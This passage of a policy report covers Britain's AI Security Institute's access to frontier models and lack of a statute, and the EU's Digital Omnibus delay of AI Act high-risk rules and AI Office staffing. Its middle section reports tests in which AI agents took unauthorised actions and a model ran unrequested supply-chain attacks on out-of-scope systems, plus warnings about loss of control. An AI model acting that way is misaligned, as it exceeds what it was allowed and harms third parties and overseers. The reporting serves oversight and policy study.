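Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement of 24 February (Parallel Parliament, 2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start.

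They were right about the institute's main work, and most of the scientists probably noticed little difference. But the government had named bias as one of the institute's subjects in 2023 and now excluded it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the defence partnership as a turn by the government towards military use of frontier models, which have security flaws of their own. The announcement described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of frontier AI and did not mention using models for military purposes. Still, an institute that works closely with defence officials may find it harder to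 criticise a system those officials want to buy.

For catastrophic risk, the more worrying omission from the announcement was loss of control, because an official could have used it to justify dropping the subject. Judging by its later work, the institute did not drop it. In 2026 it tested whether AI agents took unauthorised actions, and it warned the prime minister in writing about losing control of AI.

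Kyle did not need a vote to make these changes. He gave a speech and then explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). A minister less concerned about biological weapons could have removed them from the list in the same way.

On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, but the state was now courting a company whose models it tested. A voluntary institute has little protection if ministers come to care more about the investment than about the test results.

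### Money and people

No law guarantees the institute a budget. The Associated Press estimates that its budget is about eight times the American centre's, which would make it around $80 million (roughly £60 million) a year.

In October 2026 the government said it would invest an additional £120 million in the institute, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a few days before the annual budget. The effect on capacity depends on how quickly the institute may spend the money. It would raise a yearly budget of £60 million by half if spread over four years, or triple it if spent in one. The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats.

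*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) put the Budget's new money at £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but the £500 million also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

The institute has to compete for staff with the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing leading technical people into government although it pays less than the private sector. Their expertise may be the institute's most valuable asset and also the easiest to lose, because they can resign and a statute would not stop them.

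### Access without a legal power

Developers have voluntary agreements that let the institute test their models before release. In return, skilled outsiders look for flaws in the models, and some of them work with national-security specialists who have knowledge of weapons that no company has. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies may also take part because they prefer an agreement to a law. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain might legislate if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

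A developer may still legally withhold anything, including a whole model, the latest version, its own test results, or the news that something went wrong. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, notes that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that anyone will act when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

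Within weeks of Narayan's boast, the institute lacked access to one of the most capable models, Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not provided it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, and the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete added that his testers had seen OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which he credited to the institute's "trusted relationships", Mint reported.

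News then broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government publicly played down the request and said the institute was still working closely with both companies. Earlier in 2026 the American government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the request fitted a wider policy on foreign access.

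The restriction did not last long. On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan did not list all the other models, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ever handed over Mythos 5.1.

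When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation.

A British statute could have required any company selling a model in Britain to submit it for testing. Anthropic would then have had a legal reason to refuse the White House. Under a voluntary agreement, it could do what the White House wanted without breaking any rule. But the statute might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to a set of American organisations. A company facing conflicting demands from two governments might also obey its own and stay out of Britain. The Commons committee concedes that the firms behind most of the leading models are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. The EU's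 binding right of access faces the same obstacle, though the EU's market is much larger.

### What the institute found in 2026

Testers can also publish without a statute, as UK AISI continued to do after the White House told its American counterpart to stop.

In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

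The doubling looks dramatic, but with so few attempts it is weak evidence that the later version was better. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37 percent of the time. That the model succeeded at all matters more, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

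1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and five attempts, this comes to about 83 percent, and with p = 0.6 to about 99 percent. Even the lower rate would be serious if it carried over to real networks. Whether it does is the main uncertainty, because a real company may have staff who notice the first failed attempt and lock the attacker out before the second.

The July tests looked at behaviour as well as ability. Across 122 test runs, the institute recorded 19 actions that the AI system took without authorisation. They occurred in only 10 runs, or about 8 percent. If they had been spread at random, they would have occurred in nearly 18 runs. This clustering suggests that a system that had acted without authorisation once was more likely to do so again. If so, stopping it at the first breach would also help prevent further ones.

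The institute's most uncomfortable result came from GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or a supplier the target trusts. Nobody had requested these attacks, and they were aimed at systems outside the limits of the exercise. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such attacks in 6.3 percent of runs. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

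The percentages are relevant to what might happen if somebody stole Astra or found a way around its safeguards. They do not measure the danger of the public product, because customers only get Astra with its filters. The more than fourfold rise between two models from the same company is harder to dismiss than either figure alone, since the institute tested both.

The institute published its findings on 28 September, nearly four weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Early access had helped the testers, but the first customers had to decide whether to adopt the model without seeing the results. The institute does deserve credit for publishing unflattering results about OpenAI within days of the news that the White House wanted models kept from the institute. Its dependence on the companies' goodwill had evidently not silenced it, though outsiders cannot know what it chose to leave out.

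On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. He had the letter published the next day and read passages from it to MPs. The two directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was speeding up. They believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain" (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

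The British institute's letter uses plainer language about loss of control than the American centre has used, even though the institute had dropped "safety" from its name. The letter's hedge matters because it is expert judgement, and no test in 2026 measured how far oversight was falling behind.

### The bill that did not come

In May 2026, when MPs asked what the government was doing about responsible AI, Narayan listed the institute, a wider industry of testers and auditors, and regulation "at the point of use" (Westminster Brief), meaning that existing regulators would police AI in their own fields. He did not mention the handful of companies that the manifesto had referred to. In a June debate, peers pressed for a statutory footing for the government's AI principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One speaker cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that policy was out of step with public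 attitudes.

Over the summer, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, which made the gap more obvious. Yet the government's 7 September update on AI listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does allow ministers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that they had not used this power. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect against loss of control of AI. It also said the government would look at how to identify and report near misses, which the AI Act leaves out.

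Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told IT Pro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack. Her objection still held at the end of November, when Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, promised to pass a bill covering services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and managed IT providers. The bill would make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would be useful to a hospital under attack, but it would not give the institute access to any AI models.

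The Commons committee called in November for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, after hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, four developers and the institute. It identified ten gaps, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A power to pause training would go beyond the AI Act.

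Companies tell the institute about weaknesses partly because it cannot punish them. They might say less to an office that could fine them, which is a good reason to keep the regulator separate. But a regulator that depends on another body's testers may act slowly, and the separation would not reassure companies if they knew that the institute passed on what it learned.

Ministers' reasons for breaking the 2024 promise have to be inferred. They wanted AI investment, and Britain had marketed its lighter regulation as an advantage over the EU. The institute's success may also have contributed, because as long as developers handed over their models, a minister could say that Britain had the benefit of a law without the burden.

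### What did the work of a statute?

One reading of these three years is that a body doesn't need a statute if it is good enough at its job. The institute has kept its core remit under both Conservative and Labour governments. Ministers increased its funding after the political turn of 2025, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries as part of his plan for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. The Commons committee, with Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, called its work "invaluable", and a minister who tried to close it would have to explain the decision to all of them. Its expertise also helps it because a government frightened of cyberattacks needs people who understand them.

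The other reading is that nobody in power in London has yet wanted the institute gone. The party that took office in July 2024 liked the institute and promised to go further. The turn towards growth in 2025 removed a subject that was never central to the institute's work. By the autumn of 2026 public alarm was high, and Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since July. An agency that protects people from a danger in the headlines usually has political support. The institute would face a harder test if AI drew little public attention for a few years, the government had a budget crisis and a minister believed that testing drove investors away.

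The closest thing to hostility the institute has faced so far came from the White House, which had no authority over it and no control over its staff or funding, but could get its access restricted by asking two companies. British expertise, the money and the royal summit may have helped ministers to win the access back, but they did not prevent the restriction. The institute's remit and budget have proved more secure than its access, which is what distinguishes it from a well-funded university laboratory.

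An Act that only established the institute would therefore protect its existence, which has so far needed the least protection. Requiring developers to submit their models would address the actual weak point, the institute's access to them, within the limits of British jurisdiction. The British record is good evidence that a frontier-risk body can survive a change of government without a statute, but much weaker evidence that it can keep its access to models when someone powerful opposes it.

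## The campaign to delay and simplify the AI Act

When political priorities shifted in 2025, two large parts of the EU's AI Act had yet to take effect: the rules on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, and the rules on "high-risk" AI systems. The high-risk rules cover sensitive uses such as hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure, as well as safety parts in products such as lifts and toys. They set requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and they apply to many ordinary businesses.

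In July 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk rules by a year or more but kept the timetable for general-purpose models. Both sets of rules were in the same statute, and changing either required the same votes. The difficulty of amending EU law therefore cannot explain why only the high-risk rules were delayed.

### Who asked for a pause

The best-known request came on 3 July 2025, a month before the duties on general-purpose models began, when 46 executives of European companies signed an open letter to the Commission. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) lists Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral among the companies. The executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. According to extracts published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, they complained that the general-purpose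 duties were about to start even though the code of practice had not come out.

The complaint was fair, because the code appeared on 10 July and left providers 23 days to study it before their duties began. Google and several other companies had also asked for a grace period.

The Commission gave mixed signals. In June it had said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). But on 4 July its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "there is no grace period, there is no pause". IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that he did not rule out a later start for the code itself. The duties began on 2 August 2025, as planned.

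Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission, joined the campaign that September. He called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty" and proposed pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Although he was one of the most prominent critics of EU regulation, he did not propose pausing the rules for general-purpose models, which the executives' letter had also sought to pause two months earlier. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) reported that he thought the codes signed by most major developers, together with the Commission's guidelines, had "clarified responsibilities".

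Several national governments wanted a delay too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany asked for 12 more months before the high-risk rules applied. Governments had contributed to the problem. Each member state had to name the authorities that would enforce those rules, but in September 2025 it was still unclear in most countries who they would be.

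The American government applied pressure from outside the EU. After Vance's attack on EU regulation in Paris, President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" in the summer of 2025 against countries whose laws targeted American technology companies. The Commission replied that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory. Trump's threat concerned digital laws in general, so it is unclear how much of it was about the AI Act.

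### Who defended the timetable

In July 2025, more than 50 organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now and the European consumer group BEUC, warned against delaying or reopening the Act. They said simplification "should not be used to drive deregulation", particularly without credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. They also argued that a delay would make it harder to hold companies to account.

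Members of Parliament and researchers fought mainly over what the rules should contain and whether officials would enforce them. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the original Act, campaigned against a weaker code in March 2025. In November 2026, after the delay to the high-risk rules had become law, people from both groups supported an open letter calling for full enforcement.

The Act's defenders had good grounds to question the evidence for the changes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which became the Digital Omnibus, had no impact assessment, the study that normally compares a proposal with its alternatives. The Commission said the changes were technical and that there were no options worth comparing, though it did estimate savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million.

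But the Commission could, for instance, have compared a general delay with one limited to the uses for which standards were missing, or estimated what people would lose if unfair hiring software went unregulated for longer. An estimate of savings for business and government does not measure those losses.

### The AI Liability Directive

By then the Commission had already dropped another proposed AI law, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages. Victims often cannot see how a system works, so the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

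The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, objected, but Parliament had no vote on the withdrawal.

The announcement came on the day of Vance's speech in Paris, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the two were linked, since governments had shown little enthusiasm for the directive for years.

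The Commission could withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive by itself, but it needed Parliament and the Council to postpone duties that were already law under the AI Act. The withdrawal also made public enforcement more important, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even if officials never open a case. EU product liability law, revised in 2024 to cover software, still provides some of that incentive, but it does not cover every kind of harm.

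### From proposal to law

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. It had collected 718 responses to three consultations in the spring and another 513 in the autumn. It reported broad support for simpler rules, with some disagreement about individual measures.

Its central idea was to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards or other guidance were available. The rules would apply after a transition period once the Commission decided that they were. If the Commission never made that decision, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

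Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Talks with the Council failed in April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to disagreement over Annex I, the list of product laws that interact with the AI Act. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May, and the member states' ambassadors approved it six days later. Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

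The table compares the rules before and after the Omnibus.

| Change | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | High-risk systems in sensitive areas such as employment and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Moved | High-risk systems in regulated products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Moved | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
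| Not moved | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Not moved | The Commission's powers over those providers, including fines | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Added | Bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | 2 December 2026 |
| Added | Exclusive AI Office supervision of certain AI systems | Narrower supervision | 2 August 2026 |

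The executives had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. They got 16 months for sensitive uses, a year for regulated products and no delay for general-purpose models.

Parliament and the Council replaced the conditional start with fixed dates, the latest in the Commission's proposal. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and the Commission no longer has to decide when the standards are good enough. But the rules will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

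The legislators also reversed some of the Commission's other proposed cuts. The Commission wanted to drop the registration of systems used in high-risk areas that the provider considers low-risk. The final law keeps this registration in a shorter form. The Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to train staff to understand AI, and to make governments encourage such training instead. Under the final law, companies must still take steps to help staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

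The new bans respond to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. They cover systems designed to make these images or child sexual abuse material, and general systems that foreseeably produce either and lack reasonable safeguards. The bans, which the Commission had not proposed, extend the AI Act, although the law that introduced them was meant to lighten it.

### More than a delay

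Besides changing the dates for the high-risk rules, the Omnibus narrowed their definition of a safety component. A part of a product does not count merely because the product uses AI, and a function that only improves convenience or performance no longer brings a system under the rules. The change should spare companies some pointless paperwork, but the definition now depends on the purpose the provider gives the system.

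The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the separate law on machines, under which the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. These changes could remove duplication if the other laws turn out to be as strict as the Act.

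The delay could also exempt more systems from the high-risk rules. The rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they began, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble of the European Union's amending regulation, a company can keep selling new units of the same type under this exemption. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for as long as its design stayed much the same. Without the delay, it would have had to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

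Part of the delay will so last well beyond 2027. General-purpose models have no such lasting exemption, because providers must make even older ones comply with the Act by 2 August 2027.

### New powers over systems

The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. This responsibility also covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep several areas, including most regulated products, critical infrastructure, and some systems for the police and courts. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposed centralised oversight of AI systems by AI Office* records that the Office took up these tasks on 2 August 2026. The Commission had estimated that they would require 53 staff.

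The Commission had wanted to settle the details of these powers later, in implementing acts, but Parliament and the Council wrote most of them into the law. The AI Office can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

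A company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, or about €27 million a day, could owe nearly €1.4 million for each day it refused to comply. After about seven months, the total would exceed €300 million, the most the Commission could fine the same company for refusing access to a general-purpose model. Parliament and the Council did not add inspections or daily penalties to the articles on models. The Commission therefore has stronger powers to obtain the records of a chatbot than those of the model it runs on.

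The gap may be smaller in practice. The leading developers sell systems built on their own models, so the AI Office can inspect them as providers of those systems. Officials may use what they find only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing its rules on models. A developer's lawyers would probably argue that the Office must not use a systems inspection to get around the limits on its powers over models, and no court has ruled on this.

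### Attempts to loosen the rules on systemic risk

The rules on general-purpose models survived, but several people did try to postpone or loosen them.

The executives' letter was the most open attempt, and it failed within a month. Another came in the spring of 2026, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the Omnibus. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the EU to pause the entire AI Act until at least August 2028. It opposed delaying only the high-risk rules and called for a full review of the Act's effect on competitiveness during the pause.

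The paper also backed a clause in Parliament's text that would have required the authorities supervising AI systems to consider how enforcement affects competitiveness and innovation, and to keep their measures proportionate. It asked the legislators to extend the clause to the AI Office. A company facing an order could then have argued in court that officials had given too little weight to its business. That risk could have discouraged the Office from acting, even though providers' duties would not have changed.

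The final law contains neither the general pause nor the competitiveness clause that had been requested. Parliament had supported the clause for national authorities, so it did not consistently defend strict enforcement. The clause was probably dropped in negotiations with the Council.

France and Germany instead pressed for a higher compute threshold, which the Commission had the power to set without reopening the Act. The Omnibus left that power intact, so the two governments could still get the higher threshold.

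The Omnibus made one small change to the rules on the code of practice. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission had asked for this change, arguing that codes have limited legal effect anyway. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission judges adequate. The change makes little difference to the companies that signed, but the Commission has one fewer way to give the code more weight with companies that did not sign.

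The articles on classifying models, providers' duties and enforcement did not change. The law now also entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but the amount depends on the ordinary budget.

### Why only the high-risk rules slipped

The official explanation for the delay is that the high-risk rules were not ready. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, but the standards were late, as was the Commission's guidance. Many countries also lacked authorities to enforce the rules. The preamble of the European Union's amending regulation gives these reasons, as the Commission's proposal had in much the same form.

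Some independent evidence supports the Commission's practical reasons for the delay, although officials naturally prefer to give such reasons for political decisions. Journalists had found that most national authorities had not been named well before the Commission made its proposal. The Commission had also said in June 2025 that it might accept a pause if the tools were not ready, so it did not invent that criterion afterwards.

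The explanation also fits what happened to general-purpose models. They too lacked a European standard, but the code of practice served as a substitute. They needed no national authorities because the Commission supervises the providers itself. In July 2025 the executives could still object that the code was not yet available. By November, when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the code had been available for four months and most leading developers had signed it.

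However, the lack of preparation was partly the fault of the institutions that then cited it as a reason for delay. Governments were late in naming their authorities, and the Commission was late with its guidance. A law that needs much preparation is easy to delay, because officials can fail to do the work and then point out that nobody is ready. The drafters of the AI Act protected the rules on systemic risk from much of this delay by giving responsibility for them to one central body.

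A related explanation is that the duties on general-purpose models already applied. The European Commission noted this in its proposal, and Draghi treated the code as a success. A pause in 2026 would have suspended duties that companies had already spent money to meet, and might have annoyed those that had complied. There is good evidence that officials saw the two sets of rules as being at different stages, but much less evidence that this is why they spared the rules on models.

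This is also only part of the answer, because the powers to enforce those duties had not yet begun. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces the original timetable in Article 113, which set a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and listed exceptions. The Commission's powers over model providers depended on the general date, so postponing it would have postponed those powers too. Legislators kept that date and wrote a new exception for the high-risk rules. They could have added one more line to delay fines for model providers by another year or two while the providers' duties stayed in force.

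Perhaps the rules on systemic risk survived because few companies had to follow them, and most of those were foreign. Of the companies named as signing the July letter, only Mistral is known mainly for developing general-purpose models. The others chiefly make or use products in which AI is one component. An American AI developer must rely mostly on lobbyists, while a Bavarian machine maker worried about the high-risk rules has a representative in parliament and employees who vote.

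This is plausible, but it is an inference. The proposal emphasizes the burden on small and medium-sized companies, which suggests that officials were thinking about the number of firms affected. Neither the proposal nor the final law mentions where model providers come from, but this proves little, since a law that openly treated companies differently by nationality would invite a trade dispute.

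The foreign ownership of most providers could also have worked against the rules, because it gave Washington a reason to oppose them, and Washington could threaten tariffs, which no European company could do. Yet if American pressure had shaped the Omnibus, the largest American developers should have gained relief from their duties on systemic risk. They gained only the delay to the high-risk rules, which their European competitors shared, and they now face a supervisor that can search their European offices. American threats may have added to the general mood for deregulation, or they may equally have made European politicians reluctant to give way on the rules that Washington disliked most. There is no direct evidence for either effect.

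In November 2025, the Commission left the rules on systemic risk out of the delay. The following spring, models proved capable of carrying out long cyberattacks, including the simulated network attack that UK AISI reported in April 2026. These events came too late to explain the Commission's choice. At most, they made it easier to resist later demands for a wider pause, because it would have been awkward to postpone the supervision of such models a month after that report.

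The final text also doesn't mention this concern. When new technology did prompt the legislators to act, they explained why in the preamble, which describes how the spread of nudification apps called for a ban. It contains nothing similar about cyberattacks or other catastrophic risks. Legislators may have raised the concern in private, though, and a preamble rarely explains why they left something alone.

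The timing may also have helped, though this too is an inference. If Parliament and the Council had failed to agree by 2 August 2026, the first high-risk duties would have applied from that date. Industry and the governments that wanted a delay therefore needed a quick deal. The argument over product laws alone had already pushed the talks past the April deadline, and a second argument, over the supervision of the most advanced models, could have prevented the delay altogether.

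## The AI Office's staff, budget and access to models

The Digital Omnibus left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models intact, gave it new work and entitled it to "adequate resources". When those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, its systemic risk unit had 38 people. A team of that size can question a few companies and read their answers closely, but it would struggle to test many models itself. By early December there was no public report that the Office had tested Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that worried European politicians most that year.

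### How many people do the work

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports the most detailed staff figures, which came from a Commission official. At the end of July the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit employed more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*).

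Press reports often gave slightly lower numbers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the two units together at 71. Departures or different ways of counting could explain these small gaps. The safety unit is the better measure of capacity on systemic risk, because the compliance unit also handles other parts of the AI Act. By that measure, about a quarter of the Office works on the most capable models.

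The Office took roughly two years to reach its planned size. When the Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024, it expected 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews (2024).

The delay is partly due to pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the Office was advertising very lightly taxed salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000. That is good pay compared with most European jobs, but a fraction of what the leading AI companies offer. Staff must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Because hiring takes months, some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

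UK AISI had around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs and pay them more than ordinary civil servants. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, although one of the Office's early recruits had come from there.

The AI Act indirectly contributes to this problem, because the officials who use the Commission's powers are subject to its pay scales and citizenship rule. British ministers had no statute to follow, so they could design their institute around the specialists they wanted.

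The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In November 2025, it estimated that 53 staff would be needed for these tasks and a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Perhaps the Commission means to cover the other 15 by moving existing staff.

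Even if the money comes, it may do little for work on systemic risk. The Commission said the posts were needed for the new tasks, which mostly concern chatbots and other systems built on models. Politis reports that the posts will go to both enforcement units during 2027, but does not say how many each will get.

### Money and outside testers

Less information is available about the AI Office's budget than about its staff. Transformer cites an estimate by the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that the office has €46.5 million in funding, and compares this with the £100 million Britain initially gave its institute. The comparison is rough because the article does not specify what period the European figure covers.

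When the Commission gave its staff figures in the summer of 2026, it did not say how much it spends on systemic risk or give the value of any contracts for outside testing. Its August statement on the start of enforcement listed a panel of experts and a scientific adviser as the Office's scientific support, but did not list any contractors.

With 38 people in the safety unit, the Commission would probably have to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But Christoph warns that there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models than officials supervising those models. Signatories of the code need outside evaluators too, so the Office would compete with them for the same small group. An evaluator that had already worked for a company would be a poor choice to check that company's claims.

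### Would 160 people be enough?

Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November open letter to EU leaders, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports this number but not how it was calculated. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website, says that eight think tanks and dozens of experts repeated the demand in an open letter.

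The Commission does not appear to have answered the estimate directly. If it fills all 38 new posts and counts everyone in both enforcement units, it will have 110 people by the end of 2027 and would need to add nearly 17 a year to reach 160 in 2030. If it counts only the safety unit, it will have 76 people even if every new post goes to that unit, which is less than half the target.

The figure of 160 is hard to defend as a precise requirement without the calculation behind it. In December 2024, Axel Voss, the member of Parliament who led its work on the AI Liability Directive, had asked for at least 200 people in the two units. The right number depends mostly on what officials intend to do. A few dozen good people may be enough to read the companies' reports and ask questions. If officials want to repeat a sample of each company's tests, as the letter's demand for verification implies,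 they need engineers, computing power and specialists in subjects such as virology.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped to organise an appeal for firm enforcement in July 2026, told Soares that, given the shortage, the Office should concentrate its staff on the providers with the most capable models. This would cover most of the catastrophic risk for now, since few companies can build such models. It would work less well if many more companies could build them, or if officials had to spend their time on complaints about chatbots.

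### The scientific advisers

The Scientific Panel gives the Office expertise that it could not easily hire. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, two months before enforcement began, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members serve renewable two-year terms and between them cover subjects such as testing, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

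The panel also lets the AI Office consult experts whom the citizenship rule would exclude from its staff. On the European Commission's published list, 13 of the 60 members are non-EU nationals, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Miles Brundage from the United States. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether models were becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves AI. Most members have jobs elsewhere, mainly in universities, so they can advise on an investigation but are unlikely to carry out its daily work.

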